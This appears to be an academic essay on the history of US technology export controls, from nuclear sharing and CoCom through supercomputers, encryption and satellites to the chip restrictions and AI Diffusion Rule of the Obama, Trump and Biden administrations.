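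Truman was president, the Soviet Union was the rival, and no other country had a bomb. A government guarding a monopoly would be expected to impose strict secrecy, but cutting off Britain is harder to explain, because in Gowa's theory trade with an ally strengthens one's own side. Fear of leaks is a reasonable explanation, since Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs, physicists who had worked on the wartime project and then for Britain, turned out to be Soviet spies. But Congress was also poorly informed. Most members had apparently voted to cut off Britain without knowing that the Quebec Agreement required British consent before the United States used the bomb, which Truman's administration still had to disclose in 1947.

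Britain began its own weapons programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. American cooperation returned in stages. While Truman was still president, Congress passed *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations. Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in 1953, came to think the 1946 act was unreasonably strict towards NATO allies. He explained in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that the new law let the United States give allies the information they needed to train with atomic weapons and defend against them. Brown found that Britain gained little from the 1954 law, partly because Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, wanted to share less than Eisenhower did.

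The larger change followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellites in autumn 1957, which made American officials feel vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts. In July 1958 Congress (1958) allowed the president to transfer weapon parts and nuclear material to another country, but required recipients of the most sensitive transfers to have already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. The next day Eisenhower (1958) found that Britain met this requirement.

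A new president cannot explain why the policy changed in 1958, because Eisenhower had been in office for more than five years. The British bomb is a better explanation, since secrecy kept little from Britain once it had one, and the 1958 law made a country's own progress a condition of American help. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958), Eisenhower called it wasteful for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved. But that had been equally true since 1952. The 1958 change also depended on Sputnik, which fits Porter's view that an established policy gives way when a shock coincides with a willing president.

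By 1959 the US government had abandoned its ban on sharing industrial uses of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission and State Department's *Annual Progress Report* for the year to June 1959 described the United States as leading other nations in helping foreign countries develop peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union was the main rival both when Congress banned such help and when the government promoted it, so the rivalry alone did not determine the policy.

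### The allied embargo on the communist bloc

The United States, Britain and France led the creation of CoCom, which began work in January 1950 without a treaty or any power to enforce its decisions. Washington's influence came from its aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the 1979 study *Technology and East-West Trade*. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

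The same chapter gives estimates of the number of items under embargo. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, all under Truman, as the Korean War raised tensions. By August 1954 it was down to 170. The war had ended a year earlier, European members wanted more trade with the East, and Eisenhower had replaced Truman, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most. The later figures are easier to interpret because the list shrank only slightly across the presidencies of Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, from 161 items in August 1965 to 149 in March 1976.

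The length of the list can be misleading, though, because members could ask CoCom for permission to sell an embargoed item. The value of the exceptions it approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. American firms, often the preferred suppliers of computers, accounted for about half of the requests, even though Washington had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo. A Soviet buyer's chances of getting a computer probably improved a good deal, even though the formal controls barely changed.

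Ronald Reagan's administration reversed this trend. It pressed for a stronger CoCom and, in 1982, restricted exports for a Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia in response to a crisis in Poland (Multinational Monitor, 1987). Reagan, who had firm views, took office within about a year of this new dispute with Moscow, so the tightening fits either explanation. Critics objected mainly to the method. A National Academy of Sciences report opposed unilateral US controls but recommended that the government strengthen CoCom.

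The major relaxation of export controls came under George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice-president. In early 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, Bush called on CoCom's members to review their controls. That May he proposed to "build higher fences around fewer goods", and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that officials had hurried because they feared delay might cause CoCom to collapse. The members cut their list by a third in June 1990. In May 1991 they agreed to halve the remaining controls, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991). If the two cuts applied to the same list, about a third of the original list remained.

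The end of the rivalry best explains why a president from Reagan's own party dismantled much of the control system Reagan had strengthened. Marlin Fitzwater, the press secretary, cited a "changing strategic situation" and the rapid spread of some technologies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 1990 that American businesses were also asking for looser controls. But only the weakening of the Soviet bloc was new, because businesses always have a reason to ask for looser controls.

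CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members could not agree on which countries its export controls should target. Glenn McLoughlin and Ian Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress, describes its much weaker successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. The arrangement does not target specific countries, and its members consult one another and report their sales but cannot block each other's exports.

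### High-performance computers

Powerful computers can help to design nuclear weapons, among many other uses. American rules measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a set level. That level rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. In October 1995 President Bill Clinton announced a new scheme that sorted countries into four tiers, and it took effect in early 1996. The AI Diffusion Rule took a similar approach almost thirty years later.

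| Tier | Countries | When exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa, several former Eastern bloc countries | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia and other former Soviet states, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users; above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, with a presumption of denial |

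The effect was large, with licence applications for these computers falling from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approvals from 395 to 42, according to GAO. Some machines ended up with weapons researchers. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre, and a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military institute.

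Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days. Officials also had to check the machines after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months.

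These requirements slowed the relaxation but did not stop it. GAO reported that between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for sensitive countries, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence. In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox warned that Chinese buyers had evaded the controls and were linking weaker machines to get more power. Two months later, Clinton announced that he would raise the civilian limit for tier 3 from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300. It later rose to 20,000 and then 28,000.

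In January 2001, days before leaving office, Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 and merged tier 2 into tier 1. It was the sixth revision of his presidency, according to *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, published by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS). A year later, George W. Bush, a Republican, continued Clinton's policy and more than doubled the limit, to 190,000.

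Foreign competition does not seem to explain this steady loosening, although American companies warned of it. GAO's 1998 review, *Export Controls*, found that tier 3 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. Japan, the other main producer, had protested in 1993 when the United States raised its supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS, and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

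The growing speed of ordinary computers explains more. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 civilian limit. Buyers could also link permitted machines into a cluster more powerful than any single machine they could import. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, reportedly in response to a new Intel chip. The new limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of those chips. Companies that made such products had a strong reason to press for the change, and officials gained little by keeping a limit that buyers could get around with a cluster.

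There is less evidence that anyone weighed the risk to security. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported GAO's finding that Clinton's officials based their decisions on how widely available the computing power was, without working out which military uses they wanted to prevent. The government therefore did not know whether denying a faster machine helped security a great deal or hardly at all.

Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending these controls altogether because nobody had a meaningful standard for them, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements. In this case, a statute kept the controls in place after the president who wanted to end them had left office.

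### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, and an outsider can try to read the message by testing every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A limit on the key length of exported products therefore helps a government read foreign messages.

At first the United States classified almost all encryption as a munition, and the State Department licensed it along with weapons. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency for communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), the department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Some 56-bit products could go to banks and to foreign subsidiaries that American companies controlled. In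 2026, the NSA asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography research, according to The New York Times.

These limits outlasted the Cold War because they had never depended on the Soviet Union alone. The NSA wanted to read communications in many countries, and the police wanted access to criminals' messages. Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in October 1996 but kept many of the old conditions. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they agreed to develop within two years a "key recovery" system, which would let someone other than the user obtain the key. Clinton also exempted encryption from the legal provisions on foreign availability.

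He then abandoned most of this in stages. In 1998 his administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let insurers, health organisations and some online merchants buy stronger ones. In September 1999 it announced that it would let companies sell encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to private buyers everywhere except in seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. Foreign nationals working on encryption for American firms would no longer need licences, which ended a deemed-export control of the kind the government would use against Anthropic in 2026. The new rules came out in January 2000. That October, the Commerce Department stopped distinguishing between private and government buyers in 23 countries, including all European Union members.

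All of this happened under one president. Companies argued that foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, and that making separate products for the American and foreign markets was impractical. Officials answered that they should not help strong encryption spread, even if foreigners already had it. Foreign supply was therefore not enough to change the policy on its own. But online commerce was increasing demand for secure products, so companies stood to lose more sales.

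Other institutions added to the pressure. In May 1999, in a case about source code, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the Commerce Department's encryption rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. Other courts had rejected similar challenges, so the government might have kept defending the rules in court. The House judiciary, commerce and international relations committees backed a bill to loosen the controls, while the armed services and intelligence committees rewrote it to be much stricter. Members' views seem to have followed their committees' responsibilities, much as theories of bargaining between agencies would predict.

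Industry pressure explains the outcome best, and foreign supply strengthened the industry's case. But encryption is a weaker exception to Leicht's theory than he supposes, because the controls shrank without disappearing, as he expects AI restrictions to do. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a law firm's summary of the 2000 rules, listed a one-time review and a ban on sales to embargoed countries, and found the system as confusing as before.

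### Communications satellites

Helping a foreign company launch a commercial satellite can improve that country's missiles, because rockets and missiles share much of their technology. President George H. W. Bush moved export control over some communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1992, and Clinton moved the rest in March 1996. According to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, Clinton acted chiefly for commercial reasons. His administration also used the prospect of cooperation in space to encourage China to tighten its own controls on missile technology.

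The failures of two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites, in January 1995 and February 1996, led to the policy's reversal. The satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, worked with China to analyse the failures, as their insurers required. According to The Space Review, the Commerce Department reviewed their analysis and concluded that a licence it had issued in 1994 covered sharing the analysis with China. The affair became a scandal in 1998, when the public learned that the companies might have given China unauthorised help.

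Congress responded in the defence law for fiscal 1999, which Clinton signed in October 1998. The law returned control of satellite exports to the State Department and took away the president's power to move it again. *Public Law 105-261* explains that American business interests "must not be placed above" national security. Satellites and related items became the only dual-use technology that a statute required the government to treat as weapons. Most American satellite companies soon complained that the transfer had hurt them.

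Between 1996 and 1998, the president and the rival stayed the same and satellites changed little. A scandal and a Congress controlled by the opposing party explain the reversal best. This is strong evidence against the idea that rivalry and technology alone determine export restrictions, although a defender of that idea could say that the scandal taught Congress something new about the danger. The episode also supports the bargaining theory, because exporters faced different treatment when the responsible department changed.

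Industry pressure then failed for more than a decade. In 2009 Congress ordered a study of the risks of moving satellites back. The Defense and State departments responded in April 2012, identifying satellites and parts that were not critical to national security and contained no technology unique to the United States, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Congress then restored the president's power to move satellites, in a law that Obama signed on 2 January 2013. The Office of Space Commerce dates the first proposed rules to May 2013.

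Foreign supply is the best explanation for this relaxation, since the officials themselves relied on it. However, the law kept the existing restrictions for China and certain other countries, according to LexBlog. China also remained a target when the rules for the H200 later changed.

### How the explanations compare

If controls depend mainly on who is president, they should change soon after the presidency passes to the other party. The table gives the time between the last change of party and each major relaxation.

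| Relaxation | President | Main rival or concern | Equivalents abroad | Years since change of party | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation with Britain, 1958 | Eisenhower | Soviet Union | Britain had its own bomb | 5 | Sputnik and British progress |
| CoCom cuts, 1990–91 | George H. W. Bush | A weakening Soviet Union | Spreading | 9 | End of the rivalry |
| Computer tiers, 1995 | Clinton | Spread of weapons, especially to China and Russia | Few | 3 | Faster ordinary computers and industry pressure |
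| Satellites to Commerce, 1996 | Clinton | Chinese missiles | Unclear | 3 | Commercial interests |
| Encryption, 2000 | Clinton | Foreign intelligence and crime | Many | 7 | Industry pressure |
| Satellites again, 2013 | Obama | China | Many | 4 | Foreign supply |

None of these relaxations came within months of a change of party. The closest was in 1993, Clinton's first year, when Washington relaxed the supercomputer limit. The Soviet Union had dissolved less than two years earlier, so the end of the rivalry could explain that decision as well as the change of party could. Presidents' preferences still mattered. Clinton wanted to expand high-technology exports and presided over half of the relaxations in the table. A president with other priorities might have kept the computer limits lower for longer.

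The structural account explains why controls loosened better than it explains when. Most relaxations came after a control could achieve less, because the rival had weakened, an ally had caught up or buyers had alternatives. But the delay varied greatly. Britain waited almost six years after its first nuclear test, while the export limit for computers rose four times between July 1999 and January 2001.

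Congress imposed the controls of 1946, 1997 and 1998, and the presidents of the time could not lift them alone. Contrasting lasting pressures with a president's choices leaves out a third possibility, that a single Congress may react to an event, such as a spy scandal or a failed rocket launch, and bind several later presidents. The satellite law bound Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama, although it began with a dispute that might never have happened.

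### Few cases, chosen because they are famous

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of a new president, the end of a rivalry, foreign supply and industry pressure, especially when several of these change at once. The cases also overlap, so they provide fewer than five independent tests. Clinton was president for much of three of them, and the collapse of the Soviet Union affected computers, encryption and satellites as well as CoCom.

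Selection bias is a more serious problem. Historians know these technologies as export-control cases because the government restricted them, and unrestricted technologies leave no licensing disputes to study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty technologies since 1945 had similar military value and the government restricted five of them. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that the government always restricts such technologies, when it restricted only a quarter of them.

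This problem affects the comparison of relaxations less, because that comparison covers only why governments loosened existing controls. It may still exaggerate the role of industry pressure, since a control is more likely to become well known if large companies fight it in public, and officials may have quietly dropped others that nobody lobbied against.

The internet is the most important technology missing from the list. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it began as a network for university researchers working for the Defense Department to exchange data. It had military uses from the start, and the United States was well ahead. Presidents of both parties still let it spread around the world, although export rules covered some of the computers and encryption used on it. The Chicago Policy Review argues that selling American technology widely after the Cold War increased American power,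 partly by tying foreign economies to American infrastructure.

The internet is a counterexample to the simplest structural claim, that any American government will restrict a militarily useful technology in which the country leads. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that governments restrict a technology when denying it weakens a rival and promote it when wide use makes other countries dependent. We can use that claim to predict policy only if we can tell in advance which effect will be larger, and AI has both. Selling an advanced chip to China adds to a rival's computing power, while hosting a model for customers in Europe makes them dependent on American servers.

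## Evidence from three administrations, 2015 to January 2025

All three administrations between 2015 and January 2025 restricted access to American computing chips, though on very different scales. The presidency changed parties twice in that period, passing from Barack Obama, a Democrat, to Donald Trump, a Republican, in January 2017, and to Joe Biden, a Democrat, in January 2021. If access to American technology depends mainly on who holds office, chip controls should have changed course at one or both handovers.

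### Supercomputers under three presidents

China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, each for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. Late in 2014 the Obama administration refused Intel a licence to supply more chips for these projects, according to China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*, which cited an Intel spokesman. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the university and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. Its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gave a narrow reason, that officials believed the two machines were used for nuclear explosive work. BIS left room for some sales by reviewing applications for the four Chinese bodies case by case, while seven Pakistani and Emirati names listed on the same day faced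 a presumption of denial.

In June 2019, the Trump administration again targeted Chinese supercomputing, listing the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related companies and a computing institute in Wuxi, and adding four aliases to the university's entry. By then officials were worried about a more general capability. *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, says the listed bodies were leading China's work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second and have uses in nuclear weapons and encryption. In April 2021, less than three months after Biden took office, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies, including the national centres in Jinan and Shenzhen.

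The target and the instrument thus survived two changes of party. But this kind of continuity is easy, because few American governments would knowingly supply a Chinese nuclear weapons programme, and refusing to sell to a handful of laboratories costs the chip industry little. Keeping restrictions that hurt American companies is a harder test, and the Obama and Biden administrations differed sharply on that.

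### Obama's broader policy on chips

Outside such cases, the Obama administration was loosening export rules, and licensing for China was lenient. For a time, BIS even waived licences for dual-use goods going to Chinese military companies if the goods were for non-military purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2014 China announced a plan to reach the world's leading level in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. American companies sold it $1.4 billion of chipmaking equipment that year.

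Obama's science advisers responded to the Chinese plan two weeks before he left office. In *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors* (2017), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called Chinese industrial policy a threat to American innovation and security. China intended to spend $150 billion over ten years, and the advisers objected to some of its methods, such as demanding technology from foreign companies in return for access to its market. Their main advice was to "win the race by running faster". They thought export controls could slow the spread of chip technology but not stop it, and that a policy centred on delaying China would be undesirable even if it worked.

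The advisers accepted some controls but wanted the United States to coordinate them with allies, because acting alone was increasingly ineffective in a global industry and made allies suspect commercial motives. They also suggested that officials consider Chinese conduct when judging the danger of a particular export. For example, if China used subsidies to undermine American companies that the military depended on, the government should be less willing to let China acquire the relevant technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Supporting a Vibrant and Competitive American Semiconductor Industry* (2017) welcomed the report and likewise described Chinese practices as a threat to American companies.

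Concern about Chinese chips therefore predates Trump, but the policy it first led to was quite different from the later one. We cannot know whether a Democratic successor to Obama would have kept to the advisers' approach, because Trump won the election.

### ZTE and presidential discretion

The first major dispute of Trump's presidency over a Chinese technology company began as a law enforcement case. ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment, had shipped American goods to Iran and North Korea in breach of sanctions. The Obama administration put the company on the Entity List in March 2016 and soon granted it temporary relief. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also held in reserve a seven-year ban on the company receiving American goods and technology.

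BIS activated that order in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. The company relied on American chips and software, and it stopped its main operations within weeks. On 13 May Trump announced on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, and the next day he linked the decision to trade negotiations and his relationship with Xi. The Commerce Department agreed in June to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow, new management and a compliance team chosen by the department. ZTE could buy American goods again in July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final defence bill.

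Structural incentives cannot explain why the United States reversed its restriction on ZTE between April and July 2018, because the president and the rival stayed the same and ZTE had no new source of chips. The reversal is the clearest evidence from the decade that a president can change a restriction for reasons of his own, and it shows that he could do so over the objections of many senators from his own party.

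The case is weaker evidence about controls on technology as such, because the ban was meant to punish a company for breaking sanctions and lying about it, not to keep China from making better phones. Trump may have felt freer to bargain over a punishment than over a chip with military uses. He also obtained a large fine, so the reversal looks more like the strategy Winter-Levy calls leverage than like indifference to China.

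### Huawei, SMIC and the Dutch machines

Ten months after ZTE resumed buying American goods, the same administration restricted Huawei, a larger Chinese telecommunications company. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, the day after Trump signed an executive order on the security of communications supply chains, according to Winston & Strawn. Officials cited national security and Huawei's alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Trump seemed ready to bargain again when he said, after meeting Xi that June, that American companies could continue selling to Huawei. BIS granted some licences, but Huawei stayed on the list and the rules for it became stricter.

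The listing had left an important gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Because these chips were made abroad, TSMC could mostly keep supplying them even though it used American equipment. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them, so TSMC needed an American licence to make them. Trump had signed a trade agreement with China four months earlier, and relations had since deteriorated during the pandemic. The timing is consistent with Trump having less to gain from restraint, but also with officials having discovered the gap and wanting to close it.

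Even then the controls applied to named companies, which could move parts of their business to unlisted ones. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei also moved some research teams and technology to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

Trump's officials also tried to limit China's ability to make advanced chips itself. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government had licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019. Biden's officials pressed for the same restriction after taking over. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center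 for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, concluded that the block should in principle prevent China from making chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations, the most advanced available. (A smaller number means a newer generation.)

Trump's officials changed how the government treated a few Chinese companies but left most Chinese chipmaking open to American suppliers. BIS listed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in December 2020, a month before Trump left office. Its licensing guidance restricted technology for chips below the ten-nanometre generation but not for chips of 14 nanometres and above, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then, the administration had also expanded its controls on goods for military users to cover more Chinese buyers, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. Sales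 of American chipmaking equipment to China still reached $6.8 billion in 2021, nearly five times their 2014 level.

### What Biden kept

Biden reversed some of Trump's policies at once, and rejoined the Paris climate agreement on his first day. But he left Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List and kept the rule on foreign-made chips. This is better evidence of continuity than the supercomputer listings because American and allied companies lost major customers under these controls, and because Biden could have blamed his predecessor for them.

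Listed companies could still obtain a great deal with permission. Between November 2020 and April 2021, a period split almost equally between Trump and Biden, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC. Actual trade was probably smaller, because companies do not ship everything they are licensed to sell. Biden inherited this system and did not change it much for more than a year.

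In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out a new aim for export controls. Under the previous sliding scale approach, the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He argued that a few families of technology would matter far more than the rest over the coming decade. One was computing, including chips, quantum information systems and AI, which he linked to scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernisation. He also cited the controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia that year as proof that restrictions could weaken an adversary over time.

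Under the old view, denying China a chip had no value once the American lead was wide enough, but Sullivan considered every extra month of delay valuable. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a commentary written soon after Sullivan's speech, described parts of it as familiar and others as new.

Sullivan still wanted the United States to stay ahead by innovating faster. Congress had just passed large subsidies for American chipmaking, and BIS later told GAO that the subsidies and the export restrictions formed a single policy. The advisers of 2017 would have found the subsidies familiar, but they had warned against giving so much weight to restrictions.

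### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after the speech, BIS announced controls that required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese buyer, whether or not it had military connections. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

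BIS measured processing speed by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The limit was 4,800, which is the score of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and reached the second. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second and therefore needed no licence. It also made a similar version of the newer H100 for China, the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model.

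BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the limit on data exchange, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. To stop companies from combining several lower-scoring small chips, BIS also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip that scored 2,000 would fall under them if its area were 300 square millimetres, giving a density of 6.7, but not if its area were 800, giving a density of 2.5. A second, less strict category covered some chips between these levels. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fewer processing cores and fell just below the new limits but still ran trained AI models well.

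Unlike Clinton and George W. Bush, who kept raising the limits on high-performance computers, Biden's officials kept the limit at a score of 4,800 and extended controls to weaker chips. As the best American chips became faster, the gap between what American companies could use and what Chinese companies could buy grew automatically. The rules carried out Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

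The 2022 rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping to produce such chips in China without permission. American toolmakers had to withdraw their service engineers from advanced Chinese production lines at once. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that their foreign competitors had to withdraw only employees with American passports. The administration then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more equipment, but neither agreed to stop servicing machines already in Chinese factories.

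In 2023 BIS extended the chip controls beyond China to other countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, which prevented Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries.

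By 2024 the main concern was that China would make its own substitutes. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Huawei depended on South Korea for the memory in its AI chips. In December BIS restricted this memory and more chipmaking equipment and software, and added 140 names to the Entity List. It also claimed authority over some foreign-made equipment that contained even a single chip made with American technology, but exempted countries whose rules it considered close enough to its own.

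Officials did not pursue every advantage they had. The press reported the plan for memory controls six months before they were issued, and Rhodium Group thinks Huawei used the time to build a stockpile. In deference to allies, BIS also left CXMT, China's leading maker of such memory, off the Entity List. AMEC, a major Chinese toolmaker that Obama's science advisers had singled out in 2017, stayed on a BIS list of trusted buyers until December 2024. A government seeking only the largest possible lead would probably have acted sooner in all three cases. Bargaining with allies and bureaucratic routine explain these delays better than rivalry with China does.

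### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's last major control applied to almost the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that earlier controls addressed small numbers of chips going to dangerous destinations. The new rule addressed large numbers going anywhere, because a big enough cluster could train a frontier model and Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover.

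The rule required a licence for every destination and then created exceptions, which divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certified that they would follow certain rules | No licence, if the recipient took specified security measures |
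| Most other countries | Approval likely up to a national cap; separate routes for small orders and approved data centres | Refusal likely, except for companies from the first group that met the security conditions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Refusal likely | Refusal likely |

BIS expressed the caps in the same score it used for individual chips. Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined score of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, which the Carnegie Endowment converted to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards the cap and needed no licence. Carnegie considered this exception too generous, since a buyer could set up several companies and claim it for each.

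Approved data centre companies could exceed the national caps. A company from the middle group could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in each country at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such clusters about a year behind the size needed to train the best models. Cloud companies from the favoured group could build more widely, but could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s would have to keep at least 200,000 in the United States and could put up to 100,000 in middle-group countries, with at most 28,000 in any one country.

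Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, although the EU is meant to be a single market. Poland, Portugal, Austria and the Baltic states were among those left out. Muzikarova argued in *America's AI iron curtain hurting allies* that the division could drive start-ups out of central and eastern Europe and push the region towards China. She conceded that most countries there could not yet use as many chips as the cap allowed, so much of the immediate harm came from uncertainty about the future.

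BIS explained that it had favoured places with measures against diversion and with companies likely to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. Yet Carnegie thought the excluded EU members posed little risk of smuggling, and recommended admitting the entire EU. Concern about China can explain why officials wanted tiers, but not why they put Germany and Poland in different ones. Another administration with the same concern could easily have divided the countries differently.

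The control on model weights was new. It covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS reasoned that someone who stole the weights could remove a model's safeguards and copy it indefinitely. The rule did not control published weights, and it exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal a model when a better one was free. The threshold would therefore rise as published models improved. The rule also covered foreign companies that trained such models on chips subject to American controls.

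BIS deliberately did not restrict the use of hosted models, even the most advanced ones. The control on weights also exempted deemed exports to employees of companies from the favoured group, so an American developer did not need a licence for its own foreign engineers. Shamir's comparison with the order of June 2026 is therefore only partly right. Biden's officials had decided to control who could hold the weights of frontier models, but to let foreigners use the models.

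Biden's officials published the rule a week before their term ended, which also left its future to their successors. Winter-Levy had predicted a month earlier that any announcement so late would have "muted impact", and the Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. The rule is good evidence of what Biden's officials wanted, but not of what an American government was prepared to enforce.

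### How the three administrations differed

| | Obama, from 2015 | First Trump term | Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A few Chinese bodies linked to nuclear weapons work | Named Chinese companies, especially Huawei and SMIC | China as a whole, then routes through other countries, then nearly every country |
| Main instruments | Entity List with case-by-case review | Entity List; foreign direct product rule for Huawei; a ban on ZTE, later lifted | Technical limits for whole countries; wider foreign direct product rules; national caps |
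| Allies | Advisers recommended joint controls | Pressed the Netherlands; required licences from Taiwanese manufacturers | Acted first, then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands; ranked allies in tiers |
| Stated reason | Nuclear explosives | Breaches of sanctions, military use and network security | Military AI, weapons design and surveillance; later also misuse by terrorists |

China was the main target throughout, and each administration restricted more than the one before, but their methods differed. Trump's officials mostly based restrictions on who the buyer was, while Biden's based them on what the chip could do. Biden could act faster because Trump's 2020 rule for Huawei had already shown that Washington could control chips made in Taiwan.

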